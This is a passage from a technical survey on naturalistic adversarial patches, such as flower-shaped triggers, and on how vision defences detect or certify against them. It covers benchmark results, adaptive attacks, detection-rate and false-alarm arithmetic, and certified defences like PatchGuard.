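Zheng and colleagues made 94 patches for their benchmark, using 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors. They pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs, which gave 94,000 pictures. Nine of the benchmark's eleven defences can be tested but not proved. Eight of those nine look for patches in the ways described above, and the ninth, Z-Mask, looks at activity inside the network. The benchmark predates ASD.

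Without a defence, AP averaged 30.7 across all the hiding attacks. NutNet raised it to 76.5, PAD to 76.1 and NAPGuard to 75.9, though PAD needed about 30 seconds per picture. LGS reached 71.6 when Zheng and colleagues blacked out the regions it marked. They did this because its own smoothing is too weak for most current patches, which attackers already optimise to be fairly smooth.

Two of the attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, make naturalistic patches, and the table compares them with a noisy patch called AdvPatch. "Overlap" is the number of pixels in both the patch and the mask (the pixels the defence marked), divided by the number in either or both, as a percentage. If a patch has 1,000 pixels and the mask has 800, of which 600 are on the patch, the overlap is 600 / 1,200 = 50%.

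| Defence | AdvPatch: AP | AdvPatch: overlap | GNAP: AP | GNAP: overlap | DM-NAP: AP | DM-NAP: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | – | 73.5 | – | 71.2 | – |
| SAC | 52.4 | 20.9% | 73.5 | 0.1% | 71.4 | 1.3% |
| Ad-YOLO | 57.3 | 17.9% | 75.5 | 4.6% | 72.2 | 1.8% |
| NAPGuard | 74.4 | 65.2% | 81.3 | 10.6% | 74.0 | 35.0% |
| PAD | 68.4 | 21.4% | 83.2 | 25.5% | 84.6 | 18.6% |
| DIFFender | 51.6 | 8.3% | 67.5 | 13.8% | 72.1 | 7.7% |
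| NutNet | 72.3 | 20.8% | 80.5 | 38.9% | 81.3 | 13.0% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude from the small rise in AP that most defences do poorly against naturalistic patches. That rise is a doubtful measure because these patches were weak to begin with. Without a defence, the detectors still had an AP of 73.5 under GNAP and 71.2 under DM-NAP, compared with 33.9 under AdvPatch, so defences had much less AP to recover. With PAD in place, people were easier to detect under the naturalistic attacks than under AdvPatch.

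A fairer measure is the share of the lost AP that a defence recovers. Taking the 92.7 on clean pictures as the starting point, AdvPatch cost the detectors about 59 points, GNAP 19 and DM-NAP 21. The recovered shares are then roughly as follows:

| Defence | AdvPatch | GNAP | DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 31% | 0% | 1% |
| Ad-YOLO | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| NAPGuard | 69% | 40% | 13% |
| PAD | 59% | 50% | 62% |
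| DIFFender | 30% | −31% | 4% |
| NutNet | 65% | 37% | 47% |

By this measure, PAD did about as well against naturalistic patches as against noise, and NutNet did somewhat worse. SAC failed completely. Its overlap of 0.1% with GNAP confirms that it did not mark the dogs, because overlap doesn't depend on how strong the attack was. The overlaps also show that the three defences that learned from examples of patches lost most of their ability to locate patches when tested on GNAP. The three that look for a mismatch with the scene or with ordinary pictures located GNAP at least as well as they located AdvPatch, although none did so precisely.

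Naturalistic patches aren't always weaker, either. In the NAPGuard supplement, a GNAP dog lowered one detector's AP to 35.1, while AdvPatch lowered it only to 49.7. Cao and colleagues tested how well patches transfer and found the naturalistic patch of Hu and colleagues stronger than AdvPatch on all eight detectors. TnTs reach targeted success rates of around 94% on ImageNet, so a defence that recovered half of the loss would still leave a TnT attacker with a good chance of success.

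### Frequency or distribution

NAPGuard and the benchmark paper disagree about why naturalistic patches are hard to find, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

A picture's high frequencies are its fine detail, which changes within a few pixels, and its low frequencies are broad areas of light and colour. The NAPGuard paper attributes the difficulty of detecting naturalistic patches to the high frequencies, where they resemble their surroundings more than noisy patches do. However, Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies of five kinds of patch and found little difference between naturalistic and noisy ones in the high range, where both were similar to the background.

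They then compared the patches by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the average and spread of the features a pretrained network extracts from them. A small FID means that the two sets have similar features. For patches made against one detector, the three noisy kinds were at distances of 61 to 97 from one another, while GNAP was at 119 to 137 from them. GNAP therefore differs from what a defence trained on noisy patches has learned, which is what the authors mean when they say the difficulty lies in the data distribution.

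One exception in the supplement strengthens their case. TC-EGA, a repeating pattern for clothes, doesn't look natural, but the version made to attack the object detector YOLOv2 was far from the other noisy patches in FID, and it evaded both NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. This suggests that an unusual patch can evade learned patch detectors whether or not it looks natural.

The same figures are evidence against the idea that naturalistic patches are hard to find because they resemble clean pictures. Among patches made against the detector Faster R-CNN, the naturalistic dog patches were farther from clean pictures (159 for GNAP and 156 for DM-NAP) than the noise-like AdvPatch was (91). The dog patches may resemble ordinary photographs only in the features people notice.

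High frequencies could still play a part. Measuring how much fine detail a patch contains ignores where the detail is and how it is arranged, and a detector could use that information. Sharpening also helped NAPGuard find patches that were not in its training set. But the distribution account fits the benchmark better, since the defences that failed most clearly were those that had learned from other patches. It is also more hopeful for defenders, because they can collect new examples.

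### Retraining on more kinds of patch

Zheng and colleagues tried that remedy. They split their 94,000 pictures into 60% for training and 40% for testing, and retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. The table gives the AP for people before and after:

| Attack | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNAP | 70.0 → 76.9 | 72.9 → 78.5 | 79.0 → 85.4 |
| DM-NAP | 68.5 → 76.5 | 69.3 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 85.7 |
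| AdvCloak (held out) | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
| AdvTshirt (held out) | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

AP rose by an average of 15.1 points across these four attacks and three noisy ones that were also in the training set. SAC's 67-point gain on AdvCloak accounts for a good part of that increase. The average gain on the two naturalistic attacks was 8.1 points.

The held-out rows test whether a defence can find patches from attacks it has not trained on. The gains there were large, except for Ad-YOLO on AdvCloak, but both held-out attacks make noisy patterns for clothes. GNAP and DM-NAP were in the training set, so their rows show only that the defences can learn to find a naturalistic patch once they have examples of it, not whether they would find a new one. Zheng and colleagues also used a dog for both attacks, a Pomeranian in the case of DM-NAP, so a defence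 retrained on this collection has learned about artificial dogs but has had no artificial flowers to learn from.

The NAPGuard results on birds, penguins and a flower come closest to a test on kinds of natural object left out of training, although the photographs were familiar. In the classifier setting, *The Unseen Adversaries* gives an idea of how much accuracy can fall on new patches. Its best programs correctly identified about 99% of pictures as patched or clean when they were tested on the same patch they had trained on. When they were trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best average was 77% on ImageNet and 80% on another collection. Those patches, too, were not made to look natural.

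### When the attacker knows the defence

In all the results so far, the attacker made the patch first and the defender then looked for it. These results measure how well the program handles today's patches, but not how well it will do once attackers have a copy of it. If attackers can easily make patches without the cue the program relies on, that cue will not protect anyone for long.

An adaptive attacker adds the defence to the loss. For a patch δ, the search then minimises

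L_attack(δ) + λ · S(δ),

where S is the defence's score for how much δ looks like a patch. If the defence is a neural network, the attacker can compute the gradient of S just as easily as that of L_attack. If the defence includes a step without a useful gradient, such as cutting out everything above a threshold, the attacker can use an approximation. Zhang and colleagues did this for SAC and Jedi. They ran the defence normally, but computed the gradient as if it had returned the picture unchanged.

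In the benchmark, adaptive attacks bypassed many of the defences. SAC was easy to defeat. Attackers could bypass LGS by making the patch smoother, since the attack didn't need sharp pixel changes. Jedi held up better, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that a patch needs high entropy, so reducing its entropy also weakens the attack. PAD remained fairly robust, and DIFFender was harder to defeat than NutNet.

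PAD and DIFFender may be less robust than they seem. Zheng and colleagues attribute their resistance to the complexity of Segment Anything, which made gradients hard to obtain, and to the randomness of the diffusion model. In their paper on obfuscated gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warn against mistaking such obstacles for robustness, because a more patient attacker can often get around them. For PAD, the benchmark's attackers instead required the patch to blend in with its surroundings. A natural object in a suitable place may already meet that requirement.

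An attacker who adapts to a defence can make it much less effective. Zhang and colleagues attacked a normally trained Faster R-CNN, whose AP under AdvPatch was 37.0 without a defence. With NAPGuard and an attacker who knew about it, AP was 47.0. In the benchmark, where the attacker did not adapt, AP under AdvPatch averaged 74.4 with NAPGuard. The two studies used different pictures and detectors, so only part of the difference comes from the adaptation. In the adaptive test, AP was 64.4 with Jedi, 58.8 with ASD and 24.8 with LGS, which was lower than with no defence.

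ASD with adversarial training did much better, with an AP of 88.0 under the strongest of three attacks designed for it. The table compares this combination with adversarial training alone. All the attackers knew the defence they faced:

| Attack | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and ASD |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 55.5 | 88.0 |
| AdvTshirt | 9.6 | 62.0 |
| AdvTexture, clothes with an unrestricted pattern | 29.1 | 70.1 |
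| AdvCaT, clothes with a camouflage pattern | 39.6 | 54.6 |

The gain was smallest for AdvCaT, the only attack here that has to look natural. It uses only four camouflage colours, which limits the wavelet detail that ASD depends on. Without adversarial training, ASD raised the AP under AdvCaT only from 0.3 to 4.7. On another detector, YOLOv8, adding ASD to adversarial training raised this AP by less than two points.

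Zhang and colleagues also report better results for five GNAP patches, with an AP between 89.6 and 92.7, compared with 96.1 on clean pictures. But they took these patches from Hu and colleagues, who had designed them years before ASD existed, so the patches were not adapted to evade it. Zhang and colleagues also don't give the AP for the same patches without a defence, so the high AP could be due as much to weak patches or to the adversarial training as to ASD. The camouflage clothes are a better test of this cue against an attacker who wants to look natural.

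Attackers may also face a trade-off, since both *DynamicPAE* and *AdvSerial* (2026) report that patches that are harder for NAPGuard to find are often less effective. But *AdvSerial* also describes a pattern that NAPGuard almost never flagged in 525 real-world pictures and that kept much of its strength. So the trade-off does not stop an attacker who takes it into account when designing a patch.

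For a TnT, the attacker would add S to the loss for the latent vector z and keep generating flowers until one both controls the classifier and passes the defence. None of these studies ran that attack. It might be harder than the original search, because the flower must meet both conditions. But a failed search uses only computing time, and the attacker can try again with another flower or another object.

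### From hidden people to wrong labels

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists TnTs under image classification and the patches of Hu and colleagues under person detection. The difference affects these defences in several ways, not all of which favour the attacker.

A patch that hides a person from a detector usually sits on that person, so erasing it also erases part of what the detector uses to find them. A TnT can sit in a corner, where erasing it removes little information that the classifier uses, at least on tasks such as face recognition where no class is a flower.

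A TnT fills 10% to 20% of the picture, and Zheng and colleagues found that larger patches are easier to locate but their effects are harder to undo. Its shape also complicates detection. A TnT has the outline of a flower, whereas NAPGuard was trained on rectangular patches and marks rectangular regions, and it did somewhat worse in the benchmark on patches of other shapes.

The goals also differ, since hiding a person means suppressing a detection, while a targeted TnT has to produce one. Appearing attacks, which make a detector report a person who isn't there, are closer to a targeted TnT. When Zheng and colleagues pasted such patches into pictures without people, PAD and NutNet reduced the AP of the false detections to zero on all six detectors tested. This is some evidence that a defence against one goal can work against another. But these patches were noisy, and a defence that erases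 too much also scores well on pictures that contain no people.

The nearest test to the TnT task is a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They attacked an ImageNet classifier using the method of Brown and colleagues, with patches that covered 10% of the picture and five target classes. With adversarial training alone, the attack produced the target label on 24% to 84% of the pictures, depending on the class. Adding ASD reduced the rate to below 1% for three classes and to 13% and 21% for the other two. This shows that removing a patch by its appearance can work for classifiers. However, the patches were noisy, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the attacker adapted them to ASD. They also counted the defence as successful whenever the classifier avoided the target label, even if the label it gave was wrong.

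Repeating this test with TnTs would require comparing them with harmless flowers from the same generator, at the same size and in the same corner, which none of these studies does. A defence that erased both equally often would have learned to find flowers. To find the trigger, it would have to erase only the TnTs, and people surveyed by Doan and colleagues saw little difference between TnTs and real flowers.

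## Finding the trigger by its effect on the network

A TnT and a harmless flower can look equally natural, but they affect the network very differently. A defender can therefore test how strongly a region controls the network's answer. They can paste the region into other pictures and see whether those pictures get the same label, or hide the region and see whether the original label changes. Some defences save time by looking for unusual activity inside the network instead.

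### Pasting the region into other pictures

SentiNet pastes. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the incoming picture and note its answer, for example "toaster".
2. Find the region that contributed most to this answer. A method called Grad-CAM uses gradients in the network's last layers to draw a heat map, and SentiNet keeps everything above 15% of the map's highest value.
3. Look for two other classes that the network recognises in parts of the picture, and cut the areas that matter for them out of the region. This can separate a trigger from the face beside it.
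4. Paste the region onto 100 ordinary pictures and count how many of them become "toaster".
5. Fill the region with random noise, paste it again and record the network's average confidence.
6. Compare the two numbers with those for clean pictures, and raise an alarm if they lie too far outside the usual range.

Step 5 is necessary because a large object can change the network's answer just by covering part of the picture. If the network stays confident when noise of the same shape is used instead, covering does not explain the change. A trigger should therefore produce a high count in step 4 and high confidence in step 5. The defender can calculate the usual range from clean pictures alone, without examples of attacks.

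The developers tested SentiNet on three networks. The table counts only attacks that fooled the network:

| Network | Trigger | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Trojan trigger, a square in the corner | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | "Toaster" patch by Brown and colleagues | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet | The same patch, printed and filmed | 93.7% | 9.8% |
| Traffic signs | Backdoor planted through the training data, a yellow flower | 85.0% | 13.1% |

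The yellow flower is the only natural-looking trigger here, and SentiNet did worst on it. But that result is weak evidence about TnTs, which work without tampering. SentiNet's developers also blame the traffic-sign network's coarse heat maps, which made SentiNet cut out areas unrelated to the trigger. The face-recognition test is closer in layout to the Obama test, since the trigger sat in the lower right-hand corner and left the face visible.

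### Why universality helps the defender

A universal trigger should also work in the defender's test pictures. If it produces its label in a share p of all scenes, about 100 · p of the 100 test pictures should get that label, with a standard deviation of √(100 · p · (1 − p)). For the pineapple trigger of Doan and colleagues, p was 0.94 on the large set, so about 94 pictures should be labeled "pineapple", with a standard deviation of about 2. Ordinary flowers of the same size added only 3 to 9 percentage points of error on ImageNet, and most of those errors probably didn't share one label. If SentiNet cuts out the whole flower, a TnT should therefore be easy to tell from a harmless flower.

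The attacker can evade detection by making the trigger less universal. If SentiNet raises an alarm when the region determines the label of 30 test pictures, the attacker has to keep p below about 0.3, so the trigger fails in most scenes. This matters much less to someone attacking a single fixed camera, who needs the trigger to work against only one background. *SentiNet* leaves such attacks as an open problem.

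The developers also tried to evade Grad-CAM. They optimised patches to produce both the target label and a faint heat map, but even with the best balance between the two goals, the patches achieved both only about 10% of the time. They also could not make a patch shift the heat map to a distant part of the picture. Semi-transparent patches covering more than 35% of the picture did evade SentiNet while still fooling the network 90% of the time, but a TnT is opaque and usually covers 10% to 20%. These results are encouraging for the defender, but all the adaptive attacks used unrestricted patterns, and a search through thousands of generated flowers might find one that the heat map does not highlight.

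SentiNet takes about 2.5 seconds per picture, which may be acceptable for face recognition at a door but is too slow for a car.

### Hiding the region

Themis is a faster defence, designed for video. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, start from the observation that the strongest activity in a network's first layer is usually scattered across a clean picture but concentrated in one spot when there is a patch. Themis uses this to choose which regions to hide:

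1. Mark every position in the first layer whose activity is above 75% of the maximum.
2. Slide a window, as large as the largest expected patch, over the result. Wherever marked positions fill more than 85% of the window, treat the region as a candidate.
3. Black out each candidate in turn and run the network again.
4. If hiding one candidate gives a different answer from hiding any of the others, treat that candidate as the patch and use the new answer.

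Suppose a picture of a dog contains a "toaster" patch and Themis finds three candidates for the trigger. Hiding the dog's collar or a bright window leaves the classifier's answer at "toaster", while hiding the patch changes it to "dog". Themis then reports an attack and answers "dog". If all the answers agree, or several differ, it treats the picture as clean and takes the most common answer. If there is only one candidate, it treats any change in the answer as an attack.

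On ImageNet, noisy patches reduced the share of objects that the network identified to 14.0%. Themis raised it to 85.8%, compared with 59.1% for Local Gradients Smoothing, which looks for sharp changes in brightness. On three other datasets, Themis reached 91% to 96%. When Han and colleagues added a penalty for first-layer activity to the attack, Themis's detection rate fell to 82.1%, but the attack succeeded only 7.9% of the time. None of these patches had to look natural. *ScaleCert* (2021), which describes an earlier form of the same search, also used an optimised "toaster" patch.

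Themis tests a region's effect before raising an alarm, but it still chooses candidate regions partly by appearance. A network's first layer responds mostly to simple edges and colours, so a pale, smooth flower might cause little activity there and never become a candidate, even if it strongly affects later layers. The penalty that ruined the noisy patches might weaken such a flower much less.

Another problem is that an attacker could easily print a second flower, and hiding one trigger would leave the other in place. In a later test on ImageNet pictures, half of them clean, Themis correctly classified 97.7% as attacked or clean when the attacked pictures had one patch, but only 63.9% when they had two.

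### Unusual activity inside the network

Z-Mask examines several layers. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, first measured the normal activity of each channel, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places, on 500 clean pictures. For a new picture, Z-Mask computes

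z = (h − μ) / σ,

where h is the activity at one position and μ and σ are the channel's normal mean and standard deviation. If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an activity of 5 gives z = 6, which is highly unusual. Z-Mask averages these scores over large windows and then smaller ones, so that isolated peaks fade and connected areas remain. Shallow layers show the outline of a suspicious area precisely, but harmless objects can also stand out there. Deep layers locate it less precisely but are better at showing whether it is adversarial. Z-Mask combines the two and blacks out the area if the total is high enough.

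On the detector Faster R-CNN, a large noisy patch lowered a strict version of average precision from 35.7 to 16.4, and Z-Mask raised it to 30.0. A patch of random colours, which does harm only by covering things, left average precision at 30.8, so Z-Mask removed nearly all the damage the noisy patch did beyond covering things. Z-Mask also separated photographs of printed patches from clean photographs almost perfectly, though the two sets came from different collections, which may have made them easier to separate.

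Rossolini and colleagues attacked Z-Mask with full knowledge of how it works, but their patches did no more harm than ordinary ones. Patches that escaped detection no longer had much effect on the network. Zheng and colleagues also consider over-activation a necessary property of patches. But in their benchmark, Z-Mask raised the average AP from 30.7 to only 56.7, while NutNet reached 76.5. Z-Mask did worst on DDETR, with an AP of 6.4. DDETR uses a transformer, whereas Z-Mask was designed for convolutional networks. The average includes naturalistic patches, but the benchmark's detailed comparison of naturalistic and noisy patches does not include Z-Mask.

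Themis needs a fixed threshold for what counts as strong activity, so an attacker can keep a patch's activity just below it. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) instead uses 20 thresholds, from 0% to 95% of the maximum activity in the first layer. Suppose four positions in a clean picture have activities of 4, 5, 6 and 5. At a threshold of 50%, all four count as active, because each is above 3. If a patch adds a fifth position with an activity of 20, the threshold rises to 10 and only the patch's position counts as active. For each threshold, SpaNN groups neighbouring active positions into clusters. It records the number of active positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between positions within a cluster, and how much this distance varies. This gives four curves of 20 points each. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked pictures, uses these curves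 to detect whether a picture contains a patch.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues cite the TnT paper but do not test TnTs. They do test a naturalistic patch on person detectors, a picture of a princess made with the diffusion method of Lin and colleagues. The table gives the share of pictures that each defence correctly identified as attacked or clean, counting only attacks that worked:

| Pictures | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
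|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, naturalistic patch | 90.2% | 87.9% | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| Pascal VOC, naturalistic patch | 86.1% | 80.5% | 65.2% | 56.7% |
| ImageNet, noisy patch | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 69.8% |

This is the best direct evidence that internal activity can reveal a naturalistic patch. For the first two rows, SpaNN was trained on a noisy patch, so it had to recognise a kind of patch absent from its training data. But the princess patch was a weak attack that worked on only 66 of the 288 INRIA pictures (22.9%). The published percentages fit a test on those 66 pictures and 66 clean ones. If so, SpaNN's lead over Themis on INRIA is three pictures. A TnT with a success rate of 94% might cause more activity and be easier to find, or it might work through deeper layers that SpaNN does not examine.

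SpaNN also detects patches that fail to change the network's answer, because it does not use that answer. It can therefore serve as an early warning, but it measures control over the network less directly than SentiNet does. When Byrd Victorica and colleagues designed patches to evade SpaNN, the patches' effect on the network weakened faster than SpaNN's ability to detect them. The same patches reduced the detection rates of Themis and Jedi well below the rates their developers had reported for adaptive attacks.

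SentiNet, Themis, Z-Mask and SpaNN have all done well against noisy patches, but none of the papers that introduced them tested a TnT or any other naturalistic patch on a clean classifier.

### A trigger and a real dog

A classifier is supposed to rely on the main object in a picture, so a strong effect on the answer does not prove an attack. The table compares a dog with a pineapple TnT in the corner and an ordinary picture of a dog in front of a fence. The first column of results follows from the TnT paper's success rate, and the figures for the real dog are invented to illustrate the problem:

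| Test | Picture with a TnT | Ordinary picture of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Network's answer | "Pineapple" | "Dog" |
| Most influential region | The flower | The dog |
| Answer after hiding it | "Dog" | "Fence" |
| Pasted on 100 pictures, small | – | 5 become "dog" |
| Pasted on 100 pictures, a fifth of the area | About 94 become "pineapple" | 60 become "dog" |
| Correct reaction | Raise an alarm | Accept the answer |

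Hiding the region changes the answer in both pictures. If Themis treated the dog as a candidate, it could report an attack and replace a correct answer with "fence". It usually avoids this because a real object rarely fills a window with strong first-layer activity, and because hiding part of a large dog leaves enough of it to recognise. Neither reason applies to a small, brightly coloured traffic sign. Han and colleagues concede that their vote is sometimes wrong, but describe such cases as rare.

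Pasting the region onto other images better distinguishes a trigger from a real dog, but the difference shrinks as the dog gets larger. SentiNet's noise test replaces the region's contents with noise, so it cannot distinguish two regions with the same size, shape and position. For such regions, SentiNet can use only the number of images whose predictions change after pasting, so its success depends on how often a real object also changes the prediction.

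For small objects, the evidence favours the defender. When Casper and colleagues pasted the real pictures into other scenes at a sixteenth of the area, the network had almost no confidence in the target class. But *SentiNet* notes that a large enough picture of a real toaster makes the network answer "toaster", just as the "toaster" patch does, and asks what then counts as an attack. TnTs lie between these sizes, so a defender would need to measure the network's confidence in the target class for real objects that cover 10% to 20% of the picture.

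Which regions count as suspicious also depends on the task. A face-recognition system can flag any influential region outside the face, but an ImageNet classifier can't use such a rule because a flower may be the object it should identify. If the flower resembles an artichoke, it may even be unclear whether "artichoke" is a wrong answer.

A defender could use a second program to check whether the region really shows a dog or a pineapple, but that program is also a classifier, so the attacker can search for a trigger that fools both.

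### How many alarms are real

False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose a system processes 1,000,000 images, of which 100 contain a trigger. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images:

- true alarms: 0.95 · 100 = 95;
- false alarms: 0.01 · 999,900 = 9,999.

Of 10,094 alarms, only 95 are real, or about one in 106. In general, if a is the share of attacked images, t the share of attacks caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

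a · t / (a · t + (1 − a) · f).

The next table applies this formula to the rates that SentiNet's developers measured, again with 100 attacks among 1,000,000 images:

| Test of SentiNet | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned face recognition | 99 | 3,000 | 3.2% |
| "Toaster" patch on ImageNet | 99 | 47,995 | 0.2% |
| Yellow flower on traffic signs | 85 | 130,987 | 0.06% |

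Catching the last few attacks would hardly change these shares, but halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double them. For half the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 95% of attacks could raise a false alarm on only about one clean image in 10,500. The existing tests are too small to show whether any defence achieves this. SentiNet's developers used 400 clean ImageNet pictures, so a single false alarm would mean a rate of 0.25%. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, so an accuracy of 90% is little guide to what share of alarms would be real in practice.

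Harmless flowers make the problem worse. A detector for noisy patches can be strict because few ordinary objects look like noise, but a TnT attacker can choose an object that people expect to see in the scene. Suppose 20,000 of the 1,000,000 images show a prominent flower, and the detector raises a false alarm on 20% of these but only 0.1% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is then about 0.5%, which looks low, yet four out of five false alarms come from images with flowers. People who carry flowers would soon find the system unusable, and its operators might learn to ignore the alarms that a TnT would cause. A useful test would therefore report false alarms on harmless flowers separately, which none of the papers on these four defences does.

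Taking a majority vote over several frames of a video can correct some of a detector's errors. SentiNet's developers point out that a vote over ten frames would have given the right result throughout their film of a banana, with and without the patch. But voting corrects only errors that vary from frame to frame. If a detector mistakes a particular vase of flowers for a trigger, it may do so for as long as the vase is in view.

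The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. A person can check a flagged picture, although a TnT may seem harmless to them too. An automatic defence that hides the flagged region may cause an error. In one experiment by Han and colleagues, hiding the areas of strongest first-layer activity reduced detection of unattacked objects to 97.4% and raised detection of patched objects from 17.9% to 72.8%. If 100 of 1,000,000 objects were patched, this would recover about 55 patched objects and lose about 26,000 unattacked ones. The full Themis procedure should lose fewer, because it hides a region only after the vote.

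### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that for many attacks, noticing the attack is only slightly easier than giving the right answer despite it. The proof concerns detectors that either name a class or reject the picture. Such a detector is robust for a picture x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered picture within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

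The classifier first runs the detector on the incoming picture x̂ and returns the label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label.

Suppose ε is 8 and an attacker has changed the original picture x into x̂, which is a distance of 4 away. The search covers everything within 4 of x̂, so it includes x, which the detector accepts. It may find another accepted picture x′ first, but x′ is at most 4 from x̂ and therefore at most 8 from x. Within that distance the detector gives either the correct label or none, and since it accepted x′, the label is correct.

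The proof applies only to distance measures under which the direct distance between two images is never greater than the total distance through a third. The classifier may also need unlimited time, because no practical program could search all those pictures. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that the best robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing power, so even a slow classifier of this kind would be a surprising advance.

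This gives a way to check claims about detectors. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to reach 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which would imply a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known. More likely, the detectors' developers had not attacked them hard enough. Carlini and Wagner had already found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that properties ten earlier detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

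The theorem does not directly cover patches, as Tramèr acknowledges, because the size of a patch is not a true distance. In a row of ten pixels, changing only the first or only the last takes a patch of size 1. A single patch that changes both must cover all ten pixels, so its size is 10, whereas a true distance could be at most 1 + 1 = 2.

A similar argument works if the detector can withstand any two patches. If the detector rejects a picture containing one patch, the classifier can try every possible content for every region of the permitted size until the detector accepts the result. One of these attempts would restore the original picture, so the search succeeds. Any other accepted picture differs from the original by at most two patches, so its label is correct too. A detector that withstood every pair of patches could therefore be turned into a slow classifier that withstood any one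 patch, including any TnT. That would be a great advance on the two adversarially trained networks that TnTs defeated. SentiNet and SpaNN have had good results with two patches, but those results don't imply such an advance because they concern particular attacks, not every possible pair.

The theorem shows that detection and robust classification are about equally hard, which doesn't prove that either is impossible. Tramèr points out that human vision is usually taken as evidence that robust classification is possible. The theorem also works in reverse: a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε, so progress on classification would help detection. For patches, a defender can avoid finding the trigger by hiding each possible location in turn and comparing the classifier's answers, which is how some defences obtain a mathematical guarantee.

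## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

The detectors described so far need the trigger to stand out, by its texture or by the activity it causes, and an attacker can search for a trigger that doesn't. Certified defences avoid this contest. They assume that the attacker controls one region of limited size, and prove for a given photograph that nothing the attacker could put there would change the answer. If D is the defended classifier, x the photograph and y its label, the certificate states that

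D((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ) = y for every permitted region m and every content δ.

The certificate holds whether the content δ is noise, a toaster or a flower, so a natural look doesn't help the attacker. It also covers triggers from image generators that don't exist yet. But researchers usually certify against patches covering only 1% to 3% of the picture, whereas a TnT needs 10% to 20%.

### Votes from strips of the picture

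Derandomised smoothing, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020, never shows the classifier the whole picture. The classifier labels many small parts separately, and the most common label wins. Suppose the parts are vertical strips w pixels wide, with one strip starting at every column and wrapping round at the edge. A patch p pixels wide can touch at most p + w − 1 strips. At worst, each of these switches from the correct label to its strongest rival, which narrows the lead by two votes. The answer is therefore safe if, on the unattacked picture,

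lead of the correct label > 2 · (p + w − 1).

A picture 224 pixels wide gives 224 votes. If the strips are 25 pixels wide, a square patch covering 2% of the picture (32 pixels wide) touches up to 56 of them, so the lead must exceed 112 votes. For a patch covering 10% (71 pixels wide), the lead must exceed 190. For 20% (100 pixels wide), it would have to exceed 248, but there are only 224 votes, so no picture can get a certificate. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, found a similar limit in practice, where the certified accuracy of derandomised smoothing was zero for patches 96 pixels wide.

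Narrower strips would lower the required lead but show less of the object. The method already classifies only about 44% of unattacked ImageNet photographs correctly.

### Small windows and masked evidence

An ordinary convolutional network also combines evidence from different places, but each piece of evidence depends on a large area. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) examined ResNet-50, where each local feature depends on a square of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the picture itself. A patch covering 3% of an ImageNet photograph raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network's final answer was wrong 99.9% of the time. The patch also produced extremely large values, which dominated the network's average of its local evidence.

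PatchGuard therefore uses networks in which each feature depends on only a small window of the picture, for example 17 by 17 pixels. If these windows start every 8 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 26 · 26 = 676 of them. A square patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 36 windows, one 71 pixels wide can touch 121, and one 100 pixels wide can touch 225, a third of the total.

The program then looks for a block of windows with suspiciously strong evidence for one label, discards it and adds up the rest. An attacker therefore has to keep the false evidence weak enough to avoid being discarded, and evidence that weak may not outweigh the true evidence. To certify a picture, the program checks, for every possible position of the patch, that the correct label would still have the highest total if the patch produced the most damaging values that the masking lets through.

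For patches covering 2% of the image, the better version of PatchGuard certified 26.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 14.0% for derandomised smoothing. This version of PatchGuard had a clean accuracy of 54.6%, while good undefended networks reach 80% to 90%.

### The figures in the TnT paper

Doan and colleagues evaluated both methods on all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, with a region covering 10% of the picture. BagNet is a network with small windows:

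| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, ordinary averaging | 49.56% | 0% |
| BagNet with PatchGuard's masking | 49.65% | 0.85% |
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.36% | 3.52% |
| Derandomised smoothing with PatchGuard's masking | 39.77% | 3.01% |

BagNet alone certifies nothing because one extreme value can determine an average. The other figures are low because a larger region overlaps more of the windows or strips, so the defence has less evidence it can rely on.

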